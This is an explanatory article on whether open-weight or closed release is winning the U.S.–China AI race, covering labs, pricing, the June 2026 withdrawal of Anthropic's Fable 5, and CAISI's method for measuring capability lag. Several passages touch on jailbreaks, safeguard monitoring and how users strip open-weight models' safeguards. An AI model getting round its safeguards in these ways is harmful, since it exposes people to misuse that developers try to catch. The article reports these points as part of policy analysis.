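# Is Open or Closed Release Winning the U.S.–China AI Race, and How Is the Race Measured?

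## The labs, the two ways of releasing a model, and what winning could mean

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading large language models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Politicians, investors and journalists have followed this competition as a race since the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more, Chow recalled in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). By July 2026, Chow wrote, the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, is one of the Chinese competitors.

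The two sides also release their models differently. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models and run them on their own machines. The strongest American models stay on servers that their developers or business partners control, and customers pay for access. Many people therefore treat the race as a contest between open and closed release, and look to the latest ranking or sales figure to see which is ahead.

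### Open weights, open source and closed access

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the model works well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the file. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and offers the model only as a service, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Developers charge for API use by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word, and quote prices per million tokens.

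Open weights alone do not make a model open source in the strict sense. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or inspect what went into it. For ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read, change and pass on the source code. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with such an account, though Mozilla does describe a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code together. In everyday use, people also call open-weight models open source. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, greeted OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models with *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source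 model family from OpenAI!* (2025), although OpenAI did not release the training data.

Licences differ too. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which is permissive and allows commercial use. Meta attaches what it calls "limited commercial terms" to its newest open-weight model, which let many developers, though presumably not all, use it for free.

People pay to use models that are free to download mostly because of the hardware needed to run them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, and DeepSeek lists the published file as 8-bit, or about one byte per parameter. At that size, the weights alone fill about 550 gigabytes of memory, many times what a laptop has. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents running an 816-billion-parameter model on a desktop as an achievement, and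 that desktop setup is a pair of Apple's Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes each. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size of the largest Chinese open-weight releases, would need about three times the memory of that pair at one byte per parameter.

Most users of a large open-weight model rent it, and the developer is often the first to offer it for rent. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that DeepSeek's own API charges $0.15 per million tokens of uncached input and $0.60 per million tokens of output at off-peak times, and double those rates at peak times. Other companies can also rent out an open-weight model. Meta names seven outside platforms that offered Muse Spark Open through their APIs from the first day. The developer of a closed model decides who, if anyone, may resell it.

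Users who download a model can also keep running it after its developer stops offering it. When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash, it said it would phase out an older model, V4-Pro, and answer API requests for V4-Pro with the new model from 14 September. Anyone who had V4-Pro's weights could still run it.

### The American labs

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as the three American companies that began as model builders. Google and Meta are technology giants that came to the business later. In Gul's view, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

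OpenAI sells the GPT-6 family through ChatGPT and its API. It has frequently been adding cheaper versions, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as close in intelligence to its top model, Astra, at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. Its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are more than a year older than any model in the GPT-6 line. Anthropic sells its Claude models and doesn't publish their weights. Google sells Gemini and has published the weights of a smaller family, Gemma, since 2024. xAI sells access to Grok and published the weights of the first Grok in March 2024.

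Meta releases both closed and open-weight models. In October 2026 it launched what Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the company's most capable models and offered them through its API. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of an earlier model. Meta describes Muse Spark Open more narrowly, as the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

### The Chinese labs

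DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, is the purest example of the double approach, offering the same model through its API and on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, does much the same with its Kimi models. Its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), and its weights are public (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The Kimi page that presents the model as the company's most capable open-weight release also links to an API and to products for programmers and office workers.

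MiniMax sells access to its models before publishing their weights. When it launched its new flagship, M4, it planned to publish the weights some weeks later, as 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and costs customers outside China $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. Z.ai, a spin-off of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025. A year later, in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, the American news site Axios counted the newer GLM-5.2 among China's prominent models.

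Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, fits the picture of Chinese openness less well. It kept the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, and sells access to it at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). It releases the weights of smaller models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes one with 35 billion parameters, small enough for local use, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. Google divides its models in a similar way. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fits the picture even less. It sells its Doubao language models as a service and is best known abroad for a video generator, Seedance, though it published the weights of a mid-sized language model, Seed-OSS,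 in August 2025.

Besides these six, Gul lists Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others, which have their own model families. Gul also mentions two companies that entered late from outside the industry, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

### A short chronology

| Date | Developer | Release | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | On sale in mid-July, weights promised for 27 July |
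| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Open weights and API together |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | API |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, limited commercial licence |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Announced in October, weights in early November |
| 4 November 2026 | OpenAI | Images 2.6 (image generator) | Closed |
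| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax | M4 | On sale, weights promised |

R1 is first in the table because it changed how people outside China saw the race. Few of them had heard of DeepSeek before, and Gul attributes a $1 trillion fall in the value of American technology stocks to the company's breakthrough. Kimi K3 had a comparable effect in July 2026, and the reaction to it shows how hard it is to say who leads.

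### Four meanings of winning

The first Axios report on Kimi K3 was titled *China just erased America's AI lead*. The same article cites a three-month-old assessment by the US government's AI testing centre, which judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems. If both claims are right, China closed an eight-month gap in three months.

They answer different questions. The government's testers had examined a different model from a different company. Axios relied partly on Kimi's win in one kind of coding test, and partly on the fact that Kimi cost 40% less than a leading American model and buyers would be able to run it themselves. Axios argued that a model "does not have to be the world's single best" to upset the market, and ended by allowing that America may still push the frontier forward. By then it was discussing whose model people will choose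 rather than who has the best one. Both questions are reasonable, but a lead in one doesn't prove a lead in the other.

People in this debate use "winning" in four senses, usually without saying which one they mean. The most familiar is having the most capable models. Testers usually measure this by scoring every model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. They publish the scores as a ranking or convert them into a lag, the number of months one side needs to match the other.

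A country could also be winning if people use its models most. The usual evidence is token share, the fraction of a platform's tokens handled by a given group of models. Gul cites Xiaomi, whose models came to handle nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within twelve months of their first release.

Investors tend to care more about income. They look at revenue, often one recent month's multiplied by 12, and at a company's stock market value, which reflects the income it is expected to earn in the future.

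Last, winning could mean having the most influence on what others build. A model may matter less for its own users than for the researchers and companies that build on it. People who take this view count downloads and derived models, which are new models that others make by training or adapting a published one.

These indicators can diverge for mechanical reasons. DeepSeek earns $0.60 for a million output tokens from V4.1 Flash at night and $1.20 at a busy hour, but both add the same amount to its token share. If a company halves its price and its customers then use twice as many tokens, its revenue stays the same while its usage doubles. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing for the tokens it generates, and no marketplace counts those tokens, though the download may well count towards DeepSeek's influence. A closed model has no downloads,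 however many products its customers build on it. The choice of indicator therefore partly determines the winner, because downloads can only favour open release, while revenue leaves out much of what open release achieves.

### Two contests that look like one

Agreeing on what winning means still leaves the question of who, or what, has won. As Gul sums up the usual division, the leading American labs mostly keep their models closed, and China is strong in open weights. Rankings show the same split. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, were closed on 1 September 2026, and the next four were open.

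Country and release method thus nearly coincide, so almost any comparison of open with closed models also compares Chinese with American companies, which differ in much besides their release policies. MiniMax, for example, describes shortages of computing power and high-speed memory as a main constraint on its development of M4, and a chip shortage would hold a lab back whether or not it published its weights. There are few exceptions, such as Muse Spark Open and Qwen4-Max, so the two groups' results alone don't show whether release method or country made the difference.

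A lab's release method can also change. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for online service and downloadable weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the tiers. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek may publish its weights. If it equals or beats that model, DeepSeek must do further analysis first. Once a model reaches the global frontier in an area, its weights stay private unless the company has documented a sufficient margin of safety. A lab under such a rule can publish most freely while it is behind, so catching up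 could make it more closed. It is uncertain how firmly DeepSeek holds to the rule. The company restated its commitment to open weights in the same document, and by the next day the file was gone from its website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

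## The case for open release and the case for closed release

A large model is expensive to train, but the finished file costs almost nothing to copy. A lab that keeps the file private can charge well above the model's running cost, and it needs that margin to pay for training. If the lab publishes the file, any company with suitable hardware can sell the same model. These competitors have no training costs to recover, so they can undercut one another until the price is just above the running cost.

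Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $500 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A lab that charges $5 per million tokens keeps $4 and recovers its training cost after selling 125 trillion tokens. If competition pushes the price down to $1.25, the lab has to sell 2,000 trillion. People who favour open release argue that the lower price lets far more people afford AI, while those who favour closed release argue that it takes away the money that would have paid for the next model.

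### From free weights to lasting influence

The argument for open release has five steps, and each depends on the one before it.

| Step in the open case | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights attract competing hosts | Many unrelated companies rent out the same model | Almost all customers stay with the developer |
| Competition keeps prices low | Hosts' prices settle near the running cost | Prices are low only because sellers accept losses |
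| Low prices bring wide adoption | Token share rises on several platforms, and companies run the models themselves | The rise is limited to one marketplace or one promotion |
| Users build tools and derived models on the same base | People use the derived models in real products | Most derived models have hardly any users |
| The developer gains lasting influence | Builders stay with a model family when a rival releases something better | Builders move to the rival |

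A lab that lacks computing capacity may want other companies to host its model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had built. American export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks the shortage makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain why labs choose it.

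A lab that is turning customers away because it lacks chips loses little when another company serves them its model. If it had enough chips to serve everyone, it could lose a sale each time a customer chose another host. Some of the Chinese labs' openness may therefore fade if they obtain more chips.

Low prices matter most for work that doesn't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) puts most corporate use in this category, including routine coding, summaries and customer service. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many such tasks. Augusto Marietti, the head of the software company Kong, said that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive. Neither man is a neutral source, since both companies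 soon signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open-weight models.

The fourth step is that adoption encourages more adoption. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes how wide use of Chinese models leads to further improvements, which attract more users. It adds that Chinese labs have developed model design and training methods that are now standard in the industry. This influence can outlast any single model, because a competitor who adopts a method keeps it after dropping the model it came from.

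Influence through the models themselves looks less secure. Meta helped popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, but by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads on Hugging Face (孙, 2026, *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”*). Since free weights did not tie developers to Meta, they may not tie them to Alibaba.

### Who earns money from a free model

Chan points out that Moonshot can keep charging for its API and subscriptions after other companies begin hosting K3. Moonshot and MiniMax also sell a model before publishing its weights, which gives them a head start on rival hosts. Some customers will prefer to buy from the developer even at a slightly higher price, for instance because they want its apps or early access to its next model.

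Chinese labs may release models openly for reasons besides direct sales. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion document from the Indian think tank Takshashila, gives five reasons for the strategy. One is low training costs, which the document attributes to efficient designs and to distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Others include an ability to absorb research costs, the pursuit of prestige and influence abroad, and a wish to undermine American labs' revenue. A lab that wants to undermine that revenue could count an open release as a success even if the release earned nothing.

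Lost sales remain a problem for an independent company that has to fund itself. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight labs report trouble raising capital because investors think less of a business whose main product is free. Hedlin wants more American open-weight models and proposes that the US government promise to pay labs for any that meet set performance and safety standards. Hedlin thinks the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars. If an advocate of open release thinks it needs that much public money, the market alone may not pay for open models at the frontier.

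Other companies can gain from open release without relying on models of their own. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, earned $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue in the 2026 financial year from data centres, by 孙's figures. Models are an economic complement to its chips, as petrol is to cars, so Nvidia benefits when models are cheap and plentiful, whoever builds them. Google, OpenAI and Meta are also designing their own chips, which 孙 sees as a further motive because it gives Nvidia a reason to look for a wider range of customers. Nvidia also publishes its own models, the Nemotron family.

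Cloud companies can rent out a free model without sharing the income with its developer, unless the licence requires it. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Microsoft was considering its own hosted version of DeepSeek as a cheaper option for its Copilot assistant. Companies that build products on models also benefit. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, observes that models are the product for a few labs and a cost or a component for everyone else.

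### From exclusive capability to a renewed lead

The case for closed release also runs in a loop. This one starts with a model that nobody else can offer.

| Step in the closed case | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has an exclusive capability | Rivals trail by months on tests they couldn't train for | Open-weight models match it within weeks |
| Exclusivity allows high prices | Customers go on paying a premium when cheap models appear | The lab cuts prices after each rival release |
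| High prices bring revenue | Sales grow and exceed the cost of running the models | Sales grow only at a loss |
| Revenue pays for more computing power | Sales fund a rising share of new data centres | Expansion depends on fresh money from investors |
| Computing power renews the lead | The gap reopens with each new generation | Rivals keep pace with much less computing power |

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses this loop to argue against open models. 孙 reports Ball's view that open models are in essence decelerationist, meaning that they slow AI down, because they reduce the profits that leading labs use to pay for advanced research. In a post quoted by Scientific American, Ball also warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument. When Ball made it, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing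 to go public, and Axios noted that their valuations depended on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* argues that China doesn't need to reach the frontier first if it can remove the profit that makes getting there worthwhile. American labs would pay for the research, and Chinese labs would give away models nearly as good as theirs.

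This argument assumes that labs can't pay for frontier research any other way. That may be true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which get most of their money from model sales and investors. But Google and Meta could use their advertising revenue to keep training models through a long period of thin margins. Competition could also make labs spend more on research to stay ahead, as long as they have the money.

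Keeping the weights private doesn't make a capability fully exclusive, because a competitor can buy access to the model and distil it. Hedlin suggests that closed labs sell distillation rights to American open-weight labs. The case for closed release depends mostly on how long a lab stays ahead before others match it, and whether it earns enough in that time.

Closed release also gives a lab control over misuse. A lab that runs its own model can watch for dangerous requests, block customers and quickly change the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes this approach. The company tried to make jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) either narrow in effect or very hard to find. It also monitored use to detect and stop successful attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could study those attacks.

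A developer can do none of this for copies that other people run. Hedlin writes that users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards easily, and that nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it. Microsoft and its co-signatories concede the second point in their letter, but answer that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic says that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. So the advantage of closed release is one of degree, and its size depends on how many attacks the monitoring catches, which outsiders can rarely check.

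### Can customers simply switch?

The second step of the closed case has an obvious weakness, since a lab can't charge high prices for long if its customers can leave in an afternoon. Werdmuller (2026), in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, argues that they can, because a programmer who uses a model through an API can switch to another company's model and keep the same prompt. Werdmuller openly advocates public and open technology, but examples support the point. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* recounts that Lindy, an American company that sells an AI assistant, announced it was leaving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for DeepSeek V4 Flash. AP reported that Krikorian moved much of his daily work to Kimi K3 within days of its launch.

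Werdmuller also makes much of the counterargument. He argues that large customers stay with a supplier because of the business around the model, such as contracts and connections to the company's other systems. An individual programmer or a start-up might switch models with each new release, but a bank that has spent a year getting one supplier through its security review won't repeat the process each time.

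Models also differ more on hard tasks than on easy ones. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had to stop a software project that had been progressing well with Fable. Even Anthropic's own older Opus models were much less accurate at the work. Lindy's announcement included a similar qualification. Its rule was to move work to cheaper models "when the evidence says you can".

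Easy switching can also help a closed lab, because customers who leave for a cheaper model of equal quality can return just as quickly for a better one. It hurts the lab mainly when the lab has lost its lead, and the same is true of an open-weight lab that hopes for lasting influence. If a closed lab holds its price and keeps its customers after an open-weight rival matches one of its models, the reply is right, at least for those customers. A price cut is harder to interpret, because the lab may also have found a cheaper way to run the model.

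### The withdrawal of June 2026

A government order took one of the world's most capable models off the market for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models and disclaimed any intention of licensing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

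The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic turned off both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier lab could release a new model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent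 process set out in law.

DW reported that the government first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both models at the end of June after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and dealing with security risks. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Bove (2026).

The episode also affected OpenAI. At the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both cases as licensing in practice. Adam Conner wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, though he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The framework was still secret in October.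 In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

Supporters of open weights draw two lessons from June. The first is that depending on a closed model is risky. Customers who had built products on Fable lost access to the model overnight through no fault of their own, and foreign customers were the order's direct target. Nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own machines. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner uses "sovereign AI" to mean that a country's critical systems need no outside permission to operate. Z.ai helped the argument by releasing the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point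 of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. R Street is a think tank that favours free markets and limited regulation.

In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reads the July letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models, and calls the worry reasonable given what happened to Fable 5. If officials would stop a closed model over one reported jailbreak, they might well object to models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

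The same events also support the case for closed release. The government suspected a flaw, the company withdrew the model within hours, and both had time to examine the problem. If the model had been open-weight, they could have stopped only the official service. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models at certain chokepoints, but accepts that developers lose control at publication. Open weights would also have protected fewer customers than the case for open release suggests, because most people rent these models from a host, and a government can give orders to hosts in its own country. Those customers could still have looked for another host abroad.

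### Who signed the July letter

Nvidia's copy of the letter, dated 24 July 2026, lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The signatories want American leadership in AI judged by how widely the technology spreads through the economy, "not by one frontier AI model". They ask Congress and the administration to give start-ups better access to computing power, pay for shared data and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

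Nearly every signatory of the letter is a company that buys models, hosts them or sells something that goes with them, and most would profit from cheaper models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Meta, Mistral and Arcee AI publish weights themselves. These interests make the letter weak evidence that open release serves the country as a whole, though they don't make its argument wrong.

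By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's position is unclear. 孙 cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying regulators for closer scrutiny of highly capable models on grounds of safety and intellectual property. Foundation Capital remarks that OpenAI gives up very little by making a public endorsement. OpenAI, which published gpt-oss, could also sincerely support open release for models below the frontier and oppose it for frontier models.

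Researchers who don't sell models have worried more about America's position than about any one company's. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington security policy think tank, Williams (2026) describes American strategy as a bet on frontier models that could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. This claim is about adoption and price, so it could be true even if American models remained the most capable. Open release could also win without China winning. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that open ecosystems win in the long run, but that the next strong open models may come from the big American companies.

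### Room for both

In a post that The State of AI reproduces, Huang writes that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also calls for both, and warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. 孙 expects the United States to pursue both, with closed flagship models to earn money and stay at the frontier of capability, and open-weight models to compete for developers and technical standards.

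An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and that the other 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Closed labs could still collect most of the money under that split, depending on prices. At Krikorian's upper figure of a fiftyfold price difference, if 95 queries cost one cent each on an open model and 5 cost 50 cents each on a closed one, customers would spend 95 cents on open models and $2.50 on closed ones. The closed labs would then collect 72% of the money from 5% of the queries. If closed models cost only ten times as much, their share would fall to about a third. The two sides would earn the same if closed models cost nineteen times as much.

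Both approaches could therefore do well for years, with open models leading in use and closed models in income. This split would end if open-weight models improved so fast that hardly any task was worth paying more for a closed model, or if closed labs made their own cheap models good enough to win back routine work.

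## Measuring the capability gap in months

A closed lab can charge a premium for an exclusive capability only until a rival matches it, so both sides of the debate need to know how long that takes. To estimate this, testers run models from both countries on a set of benchmarks and combine each model's results into one score. They then plot the best score each country had reached by each date, which gives two rising lines. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

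The vertical distance, or the difference in score on a given day, is separate from the lag in months. Suppose the best American model scores 120 and the best Chinese model scores 100. If American models reached 100 ten months ago, the lag is ten months. If they reached it three months ago and have improved quickly since, the lag is three months, though the difference in score is still 20 points.

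### From test results to one score

Most testers who want a single score for each model use item response theory, a method borrowed from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Averaging a model's results doesn't work well because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than one tested on easy ones.

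The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre for AI, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. CAISI (2026) gives the chance that a model solves a task as

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

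Nobody can observe θ or δ, so a program searches for the values that best fit the results. It assigns high difficulty to tasks that only strong models solve, and high ability to models that solve many such tasks.

The formula is easier to interpret in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. The better model therefore has the same advantage on every task, whether in chemistry or hacking, which is a strong assumption. More complex versions of item response theory use additional numbers to describe each task, but CAISI chose the simplest version because it predicted results well.

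CAISI then rescales ability so that each 200-point increase triples the odds. It calls the result an Elo score, after the rating system used in chess. As in chess, only differences between scores have meaning.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the source of the eight-month lag that Axios compared with Kimi K3 that July. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving any given task, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's.

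The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice.

CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 10 and 16. CAISI's later publications describe a scale on which the odds increase tenfold every 400 points. That would make the ratio about 14, but GPT-5.5 would still solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

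These are the results behind the scores, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
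| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5's twelvefold advantage in odds isn't apparent in any row of the table because each benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. On a hypothetical test of three tasks that V4 solves 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, V4 would average 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 40%, 93% and nearly 100% of the time, for an average of 77%. That difference of 27 percentage points is close to the largest differences in the table.

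CAISI converted the score into a lag by finding the American model closest to V4 in capability. On CAISI's own tests, that was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. When CAISI repeated the comparison using the benchmark results DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek estimated a longer lag in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), placing the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.

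### Why the benchmarks disagree

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 comes within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three, it trails by 33 to 39 points. Those three include the only two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held-out, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on their tasks. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, calls its set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

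V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained on material close to the public test, deliberately or by accident. But PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, while SWE-Bench involves fixing a reported bug, and V4 may be worse at rewriting. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that set of hacking puzzles is public. Every model in the table scores above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests barely separate them.

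A larger comparison, *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar split between public and private tests. It covered 17 benchmarks, and open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The gaps were similar when only Chinese open models were included, at least from mid-2024 on. Part of the larger gap on private benchmarks may come from how testers run the models. To keep private questions off a Chinese developer's servers, testers often use a model through another host, and a badly configured host can lower its scores. CAISI avoided this problem by renting hardware and running V4 itself.

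The measured gap also depends on the weighting. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test that V4 took, so it counted for about as much as the three mathematics contests together. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, the contests, where V4 is nearly level, would have counted three times as much as ARC-AGI-2. Either choice is defensible. Equal domain weights suit someone who cares about all five kinds of work, but a company that wants a model for one kind will learn more from that row of the table.

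Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who write about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, objected to the evaluation soon after it appeared. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), they traced the large difference in score to the same three benchmarks and questioned each one. CAISI had run V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest, outsiders can't examine PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

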